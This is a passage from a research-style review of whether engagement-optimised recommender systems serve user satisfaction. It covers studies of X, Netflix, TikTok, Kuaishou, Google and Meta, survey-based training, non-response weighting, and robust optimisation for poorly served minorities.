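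Even if their account is right, Luo and colleagues measured use, not welfare, and they leave the question of welfare open. Their study supports the claim that a recommender can stay wrong about someone because it lacks the data to correct itself. It does not show that users were dissatisfied before the campaign or more satisfied afterwards. As in the two-selves model, the extra viewing could come from either interest or impulse. The platform had launched the campaign because it considered late-night viewing unhealthy, and by that standard the feed based on better data was worse for its users.

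### Do people want what the feed selects?

For an audit of Twitter (now X), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023 and published the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed they came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

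Everyone in the audit rated both feeds instead of being randomly assigned to one, so differences between people can't explain the result. The table shows how the engagement-based feed compared with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

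Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the service. But by their stated preferences, users were barely better off with it. As a rough guide, if ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random tweet from the engagement-based feed to one from the comparison feed about 52% of the time, or 45% for political tweets.

So on average the ranking did not harm users compared with a chronological feed, though it chose political tweets that they wanted less. Those tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers of the ranked feed reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also slightly more happiness.

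Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets already collected, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. People may sincerely want a feed like that, so a feed can satisfy its users better and still affect others in ways many people would object to.

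The main political results held for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, except that the engagement-based feed did not significantly improve left-leaning users' view of their own side. These results are averages within each group. Because each person rated both feeds, the data could also suggest how many people preferred each, although ten tweets per feed would make any one person's result very uncertain. The audit captured a single moment, so it can't show whether someone who got a bad feed that day was still getting one months later.

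Later evidence suggests why a feed might select content that its users don't want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) carried out the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI described, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked people how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. For each person, they calculated the rank correlation between the order of the person's values and the order in the posts, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical and −1 if one were the reverse of the other.

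The posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm tended to promote among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The algorithm promoted posts about conforming to rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

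Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. The posts people liked or reposted usually fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but with the weights from X's 2023 code, they would contribute between half and two-thirds of the weighted total from likes, reposts and replies, depending on how many of the other actions were likes.

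This is a plausible way for a proxy to fail one group more than another. But the researchers randomised nothing and recorded only 961 usable acts of engagement, from 149 people, so the evidence on replies probably rests on a few dozen of them. A poor fit with someone's values also doesn't necessarily disappoint them, since a person who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football.

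### Does changing the feed change well-being?

Gauthier and colleagues, whose experiment on X showed the lasting political effects described earlier, also measured engagement and life satisfaction. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Life satisfaction fell by 0.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a rise of about 0.04 to a fall of about 0.10. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect but not a small one. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably whether effects differed between groups.

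Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives other than a chronological feed on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these rankings or to the platforms' usual ones, and a browser extension rearranged what each person saw on a desktop computer. Two rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

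Taken together, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X.

These feeds were designed with good intentions, but they did not satisfy users better than a feed designed for engagement. Their designers mainly wanted to reduce political hostility rather than increase satisfaction. Reducing hostility is a measurable goal that, like clicks, can differ from what an individual user wants.

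Neither experiment gives much evidence that engagement-based ranking makes the average user's life noticeably worse. But well-being also depends on work, health and family, so people could dislike their feeds for years without reporting lower life satisfaction. The experiment by Stray and colleagues also did not change the feeds on people's phones. These null results are therefore weaker evidence about whether people are satisfied with their recommendations than the ratings of individual tweets are.

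### What personalisation adds

Evidence from Netflix gives a better idea of what people would lose without learned recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its system with a simpler one. Engagement would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

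Netflix did not impose these systems on anyone. The researchers fitted a model of daily viewing choices to data from two million US users, assuming that recommending a title makes it more attractive. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied how many recommendations people saw from different categories. When one kind of title became more or less prominent, the switches the model predicted had a correlation of 0.86 with the switches people made.

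The estimate for random recommendations is the real-world equivalent of the random recommender in the simulations. On average, Netflix's system does clearly better than chance, so its typical user does not experience the extreme result from Zobel and colleagues' second model, in which learning is worse than not learning. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right people for each title. Showing a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, but this general effect accounts for only 7% of the difference in viewing between people who get the recommendation and an average user who doesn't. About half of the difference arises because the people who get the recommendation were already more likely to watch the title, and the remaining 42% because a recommendation influences them more than it would influence others.

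The 16% loss for a system that has stopped learning altogether may also seem small because the estimate includes viewing of titles that Netflix users searched for and series they had already started. Users in the simulations can watch only what appears on the list. On Netflix, someone who wants Colombian films can type "Colombia" into the search box, which limits how badly a poor recommender can serve them. Search is less useful to people who can't name what they want, like the user in the second model.

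Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much users benefit, because their model measures how recommendations change viewing but not why. A recommendation might change what someone watches by helping them find a film they love, or just by being the easiest thing to click.

Netflix has also run an experiment on improvements to its recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two randomly chosen groups from a total of 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released during the period.

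The updates increased viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. They also shifted recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Moderately popular titles received nearly all of that shift, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained very little. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the system recommends popular titles when it cannot predict well what someone likes, and that better algorithms need less data to recommend something more specific.

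The researchers judged whether people liked what they found by how long they watched and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Users watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the proportion of plays that lasted that long or earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. A likely reason is that people also tried titles they would otherwise have skipped. They found more titles they liked, but the average title was about as good a match as before.

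These measures are closer to satisfaction than a click is, but they have two weaknesses. Netflix asks for a rating only after someone has watched for long enough, so people who give up on a film in the first few minutes can't report their disappointment. The company also trains its system on plays, viewing time and thumbs. Some of the updates changed how much weight these signals received, so an increase in them partly reflects the system being optimised for them, rather than greater satisfaction.

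*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* estimates how much personalisation benefits shoppers, using an experiment in which a large online retailer randomly showed customers either personalised product rankings or a standard list of bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. The paper also uses a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what they pay. Personalisation increased this surplus substantially, even though the algorithm also gave some weight to the retailer's profit.

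This is some of the strongest evidence that a commercial recommender can benefit users on average. But it depends on inferring what products are worth to people from what they choose, an inference that Khosrowi and Beck dispute. The inference may be more reliable for purchases than for videos that start playing by themselves.

### Who gains least?

Both Netflix studies found the smallest gains for the most popular and the least popular titles. Popular titles reach their audience with little help. The system has little data on obscure titles, and few people would rank them first even if it predicted everyone's tastes perfectly.

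That second reason makes the result difficult to interpret for niche users. In Aridor and colleagues' model, the gain from a better algorithm for a given type of title is the share of users whose favourite is of that type, multiplied by the increase in the system's chance of finding it. Suppose 40% of users would most enjoy a moderately popular title, and an update raises the chance of finding it from 50% to 55%. That adds two well-matched users in every 100. If 2% would most enjoy an obscure title, and the update raises the chance of finding it from 10% to 20%, that adds one in every 500. The second group has benefited more per person, yet the overall figures for obscure titles would barely change, much as if the update had done nothing for this group.

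Netflix's published comparison groups titles by popularity rather than users by taste, so it can't distinguish these cases. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* notes that customers in the retail experiment benefited unequally from personalised rankings, but gives no details of who benefited less.

A smaller experiment shows how uneven effects can cancel out completely in an average. In *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026), participants chose products online with the help of other people's ratings. This was not a live platform, so the experimenters could set what each product was worth to each participant, and earnings therefore measured welfare directly.

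Ratings helped people choose better products and earn more when everyone had the same tastes. When there were two kinds of consumer with different tastes, a single overall rating left average earnings unchanged but shifted money to whichever kind the early ratings happened to favour. Separate ratings for each kind and algorithmic recommendations both worked better than the single rating, so personalisation helped in this case.

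On real platforms, studies in which people report how they feel are usually too small to detect harm to a small group. If an algorithm harmed 2% of users, the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues would have included about 100 of them, or 50 per feed. Even if the researchers had known who they were, they could have reliably detected only an effect of at least about 0.56 standard deviations, four times the effect they found on engagement. An effect of that size would have moved the average across all participants by about 0.01 standard deviations, too little to notice. The Facebook experiment on borderline videos, described earlier, selected an unusual group and had enough people in it, but it recorded their interactions, not their satisfaction.

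Netflix's experiment was large enough to detect small effects in a small group of subscribers. One per cent of the subscribers in it is more than 85,000 people, and if half of them had received the updates, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations would have been detectable. Netflix could use viewing histories to identify people who mostly watch obscure titles, then send a short survey to those with and without the updates to find out whether the updates had left them more satisfied.

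## Does asking users whether they are satisfied solve the problem?

Several large platforms ask a small share of their users what they think of a video and train their recommenders on the answers. These answers are more direct evidence of satisfaction than clicks or watch time. But a platform gets very few answers from any one person, so it has to predict the rest.

### From a few answers to a ranking

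The platform surveys a sample of viewings, trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any video, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe TikTok's version with this formula:

final score = other scores + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted chance that the user would give answer *i*, such as "I don't like it", and *w*ᵢ is the weight the platform assigns to that answer. The other scores are predictions of engagement, such as likes and follows.

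Suppose one video scores 1.0 on engagement and has a 30% chance that the user will answer "I don't like it". Another scores 0.8 and has a 5% chance of that answer. If the answer has a weight of −2, the first video drops to 0.4 and the second to 0.7, so the second ranks higher. If the weight is −0.5, the first stays ahead, at 0.85 against 0.78. The platform therefore still has to decide how much weight to give an answer, as X did when it gave a reply a weight of 13.5.

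Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a Google system in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* that multiplies the engagement a recommendation brings by the predicted chance that the user would rate the item four or five out of five. If that chance is below a cut-off, the reward is zero. A cut-off of 75% gave the best results. An hour of viewing with a predicted chance of 80% still gets a higher reward than 45 minutes with a chance of 100%, so the system still favours long viewing among items that pass the cut-off.

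The same study gives a good reason to ask users. Across more than two million survey answers, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often rated it very differently, so their answers contained information that the proportion finished did not.

### How Kuaishou trains on answers

The Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou uses a more elaborate system called EASQ, which Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. A small box at the bottom of the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" without leaving the video.

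Answers are so rare that, in ordinary training, they would have little influence compared with clicks and watch time. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Kuaishou system that addressed this by first training a separate model to predict the missing answers, then training the recommender on those predictions. EASQ learns from behaviour and answers at the same time, so it can respond to new answers as they arrive.

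To do this, EASQ trains a separate set of parameters on the survey answers. One layer of the main network multiplies a list of features *x*, describing the user and the video, by a table of numbers *W*₀. A small add-on, of a type known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), computes *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables than *W*₀. Two pathways receive the sum *W*₀*x* + *BAx*. One predicts which videos the user will prefer according to their behaviour, and its errors change *W*₀ but not the add-on. The other predicts survey answers, and its errors change the add-on but not *W*₀. This keeps training on either kind of data from overwriting what the system learned from the other.

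Only the behaviour pathway ranks videos for users, so the system needs a way to pass on what the answers reveal. The add-on does some of this. The rest comes from a version of direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. EASQ takes a video that satisfied the user and one that did not, and reduces

−ln σ(β[ln(*y*⁺/*s*⁺) − ln(*y*⁻/*s*⁻)]),

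where *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the behaviour pathway's scores for the satisfying and dissatisfying video, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the survey pathway's scores, σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and β is 0.1. This raises *y*⁺ relative to *y*⁻.

The push is stronger when the behaviour pathway favours the satisfying video less than the survey pathway does, but β is so small that this hardly matters. Suppose the behaviour pathway scores the two videos 0.4 and 0.5, and the survey pathway scores them 0.6 and 0.3. The push would be only about 4% weaker if the two pathways agreed. By this formula, the step works much like training the ranking directly on pairs of answers.

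Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two settings within the platform. The table shows the change from the existing system.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Engagement and reported satisfaction both rose, so the platform did not have to trade one for the other, but the gains were small. If one answer in ten was "Dissatisfied" before the change, a relative fall of 1.13% would mean about one fewer "Dissatisfied" answer in every 900. A week is also too short to show whether the change helped users whom the system had been failing for months.

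### One answer in 100 days

Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of these questions, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. A platform with a billion views a day could still collect up to 100,000 answers daily, which is plenty for learning what satisfies people in general. But someone who watches 100 videos a day would give at most about one answer every 100 days.

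The preference step may use answers from even fewer people. Its formula compares two videos for the same user, so a user must give at least one "Satisfied" and one "Dissatisfied" answer to contribute a pair.

For almost every recommendation, then, the system predicts a person's satisfaction from the answers of people who resemble them, mostly in behaviour. It still can't distinguish a satisfied user from a dissatisfied one if both have the same records.

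A person's own answers could correct this, but slowly. Suppose, for example, that 95% of users who watch cooking videos to the end are satisfied with 90% of them. The other 5% watch compulsively and are satisfied with only 30%. If their records look alike, the system should start with a 5% estimate that a given user is compulsive. By Bayes' rule, one "Dissatisfied" answer raises the estimate to 27%, and a second raises it to 72%. For someone who watches 100 videos a day, those two answers would take at least 200 days to arrive. Only a system that tracked each person's answers could use them this way.

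The designs differ in how much they depend on behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that relies on it heavily. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and the model predicts the answer using, among other inputs, the main recommender's existing predictions of what the user will do. Google's system bases its satisfaction predictions on descriptions of users and items learned from engagement, and the survey answers can't change those descriptions. EASQ's add-on is a little less constrained, since it can learn new combinations of the features from the answers.

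Surveys can still show that a type of behaviour means something different from what the designers assumed. If people who reply to political posts usually say they didn't want to see them, the model can learn to stop treating those replies as a good sign. It can also learn exceptions for some users, provided they differ from others in some way that the system records. The viewer who opens every film to find out what it is would be easy to recognise, and answers from a few thousand such viewers would show that their clicks mean little.

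Meta's survey-trained model was substantially better than its previous rule at identifying videos that matched people's interests. Of the videos the previous rule picked out, 48.3% were real matches, and it found 45.4% of all real matches. The survey-trained model raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. However, more than a third of the videos the model identified as matches were not, according to users. Meta lists people with sparse viewing histories among those it still needs to serve better.

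### Checking predictions for one person

A model can predict survey answers well without being able to predict which videos a particular person would like. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so a model could get many answers right just by predicting high ratings for them. In Google's tests, information about the user, their history and their circumstances predicted answers about as well as all the information about the item, including how long the person had spent on it. Combining the two worked better.

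To rank videos for one user, the model has to distinguish that user's good videos from their bad ones. TikTok rarely had answers from the same person about several videos, which it needed to test this directly. Yu and colleagues instead tested whether the predictions separated the videos each person had liked, shared or saved from the rest. For questions about inappropriate content, they used dislikes and reports. The part of the evaluation that matters most to an individual therefore again treats behaviour as the correct answer.

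The same difficulty affects how Google measures success. In its month-long experiment, five-star survey ratings rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. But because survey answers are scarce, the main measure combined engagement with the predictions of a second satisfaction model. By that measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The second model has a different structure and uses different inputs from the one that trains the recommender, which makes the comparison more credible. But both are trained on answers from the roughly 2% of people who respond, so they could make the same mistakes about everyone else.

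### When the question appears

Kuaishou asks users whether they are satisfied only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would have seen enough to judge. It also lets the survey reach users who keep watching something they don't enjoy, when watch time is most misleading.

Surveys that ask only about videos people have watched for long enough miss the ones they abandon at once. Suppose a user is shown 100 videos, watches 40 long enough to be asked about them, and is satisfied with 30. With a new feed, the user watches only 20 that long and is satisfied with 18. The survey score rises from 75% to 90%, although the user has found 12 fewer videos they like. The system also records skips, so an operator who looks at both measures will notice the problem, but the survey score alone would be misleading. *Retentive Relevance*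 (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate set of surveys in which Meta avoided this problem by asking about videos chosen at random, including ones people had skipped.

A survey also can't replace exploration. If the user who likes only category 90 answered "Dissatisfied" every time, the system could detect that it was failing, but it couldn't determine from those answers what to recommend instead.

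### What agreement with behaviour proves

Li and colleagues tested their survey question by comparing users' answers with their behaviour. Users who answered "Satisfied" showed more positive behaviour towards the video they were asked about than they did on average, and those who answered "Dissatisfied" showed less. The researchers conclude that the answers are a reliable guide to satisfaction.

The result does show that people aren't answering the survey at random. But a survey that agreed perfectly with behaviour would add nothing. A platform needs the survey for cases in which behaviour misleads, and agreement with behaviour is weak evidence about those cases.

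An average can also hide people who are less likely to like or share the videos that satisfy them. Suppose 90% of users like or share 60% of the videos that satisfy them and 20% of those that don't, while for the other 10% the figures are reversed. Across all users, the rates are 56% and 24%, so the survey still passes the test easily. A model that learned this overall pattern would be wrong about one user in ten. Google's finding that people who behaved alike gave different survey answers is better evidence for surveys, because it concerns cases where answers and behaviour disagree.

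### Who answers

People are more likely to answer a satisfaction survey when they are satisfied. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found this in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a study of a large Google recommender on which about 2% of surveys got a response. For example, if users are satisfied half the time and answer 3% of surveys when satisfied but 1% when not, then 75% of the answers will be positive.

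Google and TikTok correct for non-response with inverse propensity weighting, as does Kuaishou's earlier system. A second model predicts how likely each survey was to get a response, and each answer counts in inverse proportion to that likelihood. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts four times as much as one from someone with a 4% chance. Meta also weights its survey answers for non-response. EASQ's training formulas contain no such weights.

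The correction works if the system's records account for who responds. In the example above, suppose the records contain no information about whether a user is satisfied. The model then predicts a 2% response rate for everyone, so all answers get the same weight and the estimate stays at 75%. More answers won't help, because the system still has no data on what the people who didn't respond thought.

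Very large weights also make the estimates unstable, so platforms usually cap them. Google's 2020 system set its limits using the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates, so the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer still counted for less than the theory requires.

Weighting seems to help reluctant users. TikTok measured how often its model gave a higher score to a viewing that drew an "I don't like it" than to one that didn't. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Without weighting, the rate was 74% overall, but 71% for the quarter of surveys least likely to get a response and 67% for the next quarter. Weighting raised the rates for these two groups to 86% and 72%, respectively. However, the results for reluctant users include only those who responded. Yu and colleagues add that some people may answer at random.

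A longer questionnaire could ask about more than a single video, but people have to be willing to fill it in. POPROX, a research platform that has emailed personalised news from the Associated Press since January 2025, sends its readers a short survey every week. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that POPROX needs the survey because many people read only the headlines in the newsletter, so their clicks reveal little about their satisfaction. The questions rotate over five weeks and cover readers' experience, needs and personal characteristics, with one question per topic. Even so, very few readers responded, and the team is considering incentives.

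### Inferring value from one trusted action

An operator can also avoid surveys by choosing one action whose meaning it trusts. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) does this with Twitter's notifications about tweets. It assumes that a user who clicks "See less often" never values the notification, and uses that click as an "anchor" to work out what other actions imply about value.

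The idea follows from the rules of probability. If only unvalued notifications draw the complaint, then

P(not valued | action) = P(complaint | action) / P(complaint | not valued, action).

Suppose users complain about 2% of the notifications they don't value, whether they click, reply or do neither. If they complain about 0.8% of the notifications they click, they didn't value 40% of those and valued the other 60%. If they complain about only 0.1% of the notifications they reply to, they valued 95% of those.

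The estimate depends on what the designer assumes about complaints. People may click to find out what a tweet is and only then decide that they don't want it. If clicking doubles the chance that they complain about an unvalued notification, from 2% to 4%, the estimated chance that they value a clicked notification rises from 60% to 80%. On Twitter, this estimate was 32% when the researchers ignored the link between opening a notification and complaining about it, and 65% when they included it. With the link included, the estimate for a reply was 93%.

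Complaints of this kind can be collected without a survey, and the method estimates weights from data instead of relying on hand-picked ones. But it assumes that each combination of actions means the same thing for every user. Someone who replies only to tweets that infuriate them gets the same 93% as everyone else, and if someone never uses the complaint button, the system has no way to detect its mistake.

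The method also assumes that the recommender is better than chance. To estimate how often people open notifications they do and don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by the algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. This rules out the outcome that Zobel and colleagues warn of, in which a recommender does worse than random.

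Milli, Belli and Hardt did not judge their method by engagement because it was meant to measure something else. They suggest checking its estimates against surveys, and argue that platforms need to give users richer ways to respond. They say that if a platform recorded only clicks, no measure derived from them would deserve much trust.

### Do the answers predict whether people come back?

If a survey captures lasting value, we might expect its answers to predict whether people return. Bakhshi and colleagues tested three questions on a large social media platform, collecting about 199,000 answers in 18 countries. They predicted whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day, first using records of behaviour and personal characteristics, then adding the person's answer to one of the questions. In the last two columns, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect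 prediction.

| Question added | Correct predictions | Score, all users | Score, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the last question significantly improved the predictions. The two questions that come closest to asking about satisfaction added almost nothing to what the records already showed.

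This could mean that satisfaction with one video is a poor measure of lasting value, or that returning is. A compulsive user may correctly predict that they will return while saying that the videos were a waste of time. Bakhshi and colleagues treat return as the outcome that matters, which suits a company that wants to keep its users. For a user whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, asking whether the video was worth the time may be the better measure because the answer doesn't predict return.

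Other evidence links satisfaction to use more closely. Meta reports better retention after it began ranking Reels by predicted interest, although it trained that model on the same question about interests that failed to predict return here. The two results are compatible, because a person's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return the next day, even if improving the whole feed increases retention. Yu and colleagues report that the share of positive survey answers at TikTok has moved closely with the number of daily users. This overall trend can't show whether the people who stayed were the satisfied ones.

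### Do they predict regret?

Regret is closer to the harm that surveys are meant to prevent. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) distinguishes regret from a passing feeling because regret involves comparing what happened with what could have happened. A person who regrets a session judges afterwards that it conflicted with their values. Li and colleagues chose their survey question to capture the immediate experience of a video, so someone may honestly answer "Satisfied" and regret the session later.

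Some evidence links recommendations to regret. *Before You Scroll Again* cites *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, which found that people felt more regret when they watched algorithmically recommended content. Some participants said they regretted it more than content from accounts they subscribed to, whereas people found messaging friends meaningful. Regret was highest when people ended up doing something other than what they had opened the app to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions. These are associations, and they don't show whether a "Satisfied" answer during a session makes later regret less likely.

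Asking about a single video is a poor way to find out whether people are satisfied with how they spent their time. Someone can enjoy each of 60 short clips and still wish they had spent the hour differently. A platform could ask about the whole session instead, but people have far fewer sessions than views, so it would have to ask after a larger share of them to get as many answers. If someone watches 100 videos a day over five sessions and answers 2% of surveys, the platform would have to ask after one session in ten to get the same one answer every 100 days.

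## What protects users when nobody knows what the proxy has missed?

Better click models and penalties for shifting people's preferences work only against faults that somebody has already described. An operator who doesn't know what the proxy has missed can still keep trying random recommendations, train the system for the people it serves worst, or let users correct it.

### Exploration that never stops

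Permanent exploration helps users whom the system has misjudged for lack of data, like the viewer who stopped getting documentaries after one unlucky film. The sleep-reminder campaign may have accidentally helped some viewers in this way.

Exploration helps a user much less when the system misreads their clicks. If ε stays at 0.1, the user who likes only category 90 gets 0.02 liked films per list, compared with 0.2 from a random recommender. Exploration also makes other users' lists worse. In the simulated service where the best list has 15 liked films and a random one has 12.5, exploring a tenth of the time gives an ordinary user 0.25 fewer liked films per list. The mixed lists of Besbes and colleagues reduce this loss because they give up one place in the list to exploration instead of all of them.

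The order of the list matters more for this user. Zobel and colleagues point out that a random order would give the category this user likes a chance to appear near the top, but shuffling every list would make people less likely to see the film that would otherwise be ranked first. If people have a 90% chance of carrying on after each item, they always see the film at the top of a list of 20, but they see a film in a random position only about 44% of the time.

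The system could instead shuffle only the exploring lists. These contain random categories anyway, so ordinary users would lose nothing more. Each exploring list that included category 90 would end the perfect click averages of the categories below it, which would be about half of the other 19. After about 16 lists that included category 90, too few perfect categories would remain to keep it out. With ε at 0.1, that would take about 800 lists in total.

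This rescue can fail if the user sometimes overlooks a film they like, because category 90 then loses its perfect average too. Calculating the averages from the shuffled lists alone would prevent this failure. If the user overlooks one liked film in twenty, category 90 would get a click in 95% of its appearances on those lists, and every other category in about 91%. But the system would need roughly 10,000 lists to tell these rates apart reliably.

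Random lists and random order both help the system learn what people click on, but they don't protect users who click on things that are bad for them. In the two-selves model, better exploration would find the most moreish content sooner, and in the model of drifting tastes, a little exploration sped up the drift.

### A permanent comparison group

An operator could also keep a small group of users on a feed that ignores their behaviour. This would reveal slow effects, such as changes in taste or users leaving, which occasional random lists can't isolate because the users who see them also see the learned feed.

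Keeping 1% of users on random recommendations would reduce the platform's total viewing by only about 0.16%, based on the Netflix estimate described earlier that random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%. The users in that group would bear most of the burden. Moving them out after a few months would be fairer, but would give the operator less time to observe any harm.

Such a group is useful only if the operator compares something other than the proxy, since the feed that fails the user who likes category 90 would get more clicks. Surveys and the number of people who quit are better measures.

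Small groups of users also need separate analysis. Suppose a service has 10 million users, keeps 1% of them on the random feed, and knows from earlier records which 2% of all users have unusual tastes. It could then compare about 2,000 of these people on the random feed with 198,000 on the learned one, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If the records don't identify these people, their results are averaged in with everyone else's.

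### How average training drives a minority away

Machine-learning systems usually learn by minimising their average loss, a measure of how badly they serve each user. A small group has little influence on this average. If badly served people leave, the group shrinks and its influence falls further. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process. If group *k* has λₖ members and a loss of *R*ₖ, its size in the next round is

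λₖ × ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ,

where ν is the share of members who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b*ₖ is the number who join.

In one of their examples, the system has to choose a single setting for everyone. One group's ideal setting is −1 and the other's is 1. A user's loss, *R*, is the squared distance between the chosen setting and their ideal, and they stay with probability e^−*R*. The setting with the lowest average loss is the average of everyone's ideals. The table adds starting numbers of 190 users in the first group and 127 in the second, with 100 new users joining each group every round.

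| Round | Majority's share of users | Setting | Majority who stay | Minority who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.20 | 53% | 24% |
| 10 | 72% | −0.44 | 73% | 13% |
| 20 | 85% | −0.71 | 92% | 5% |

This can happen even when the groups start out equal in size. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance between the groups is unstable under these rules, and the same formulas imply that any small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. They also simulated two equally large groups that one classifier could serve well. In most runs, training to minimise average loss served one group much worse after about 300 rounds.

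### Training for the people served worst

Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. The system minimises its loss on the least favourable mix of users that it could plausibly face, instead of the mix in its data. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but the operator has to choose a floor, *a*, for the size of the smallest group to protect. The system then minimises the lowest value, over all choices of η, of

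*C* √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η, where *C* = √(2(1/*a* − 1)² + 1).

The symbol ₊ means that negative values count as zero, so losses below η have no effect and losses above it count more as they grow. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the result is never lower than the loss of any group at least as large as the floor, so reducing it limits how badly the system can serve such a group.

Suppose 90 users have a loss of 0.1 and 10 have a loss of 0.9. The average is 0.18, but with a floor of 10% the robust measure is 0.9, the loss of the badly served group. In the example with one setting, robust training would set it to 0, and the groups would stay the same size.

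That protection can leave the service with fewer users. At a setting of 0, only 37% of each group stays from one round to the next, and the service settles at about 316 users. With average training, it has 729 users by round 20, about 85% of them in the majority. A company that wants more users would prefer average training unless it could tell the groups apart and give each its own setting.

The choice is also a moral one. Hashimoto and colleagues connect their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They acknowledge the objection that this principle is extremely risk-averse. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) adds that such robust methods can't be extended to other standards of fairness, such as demographic parity, which compares outcomes between groups.

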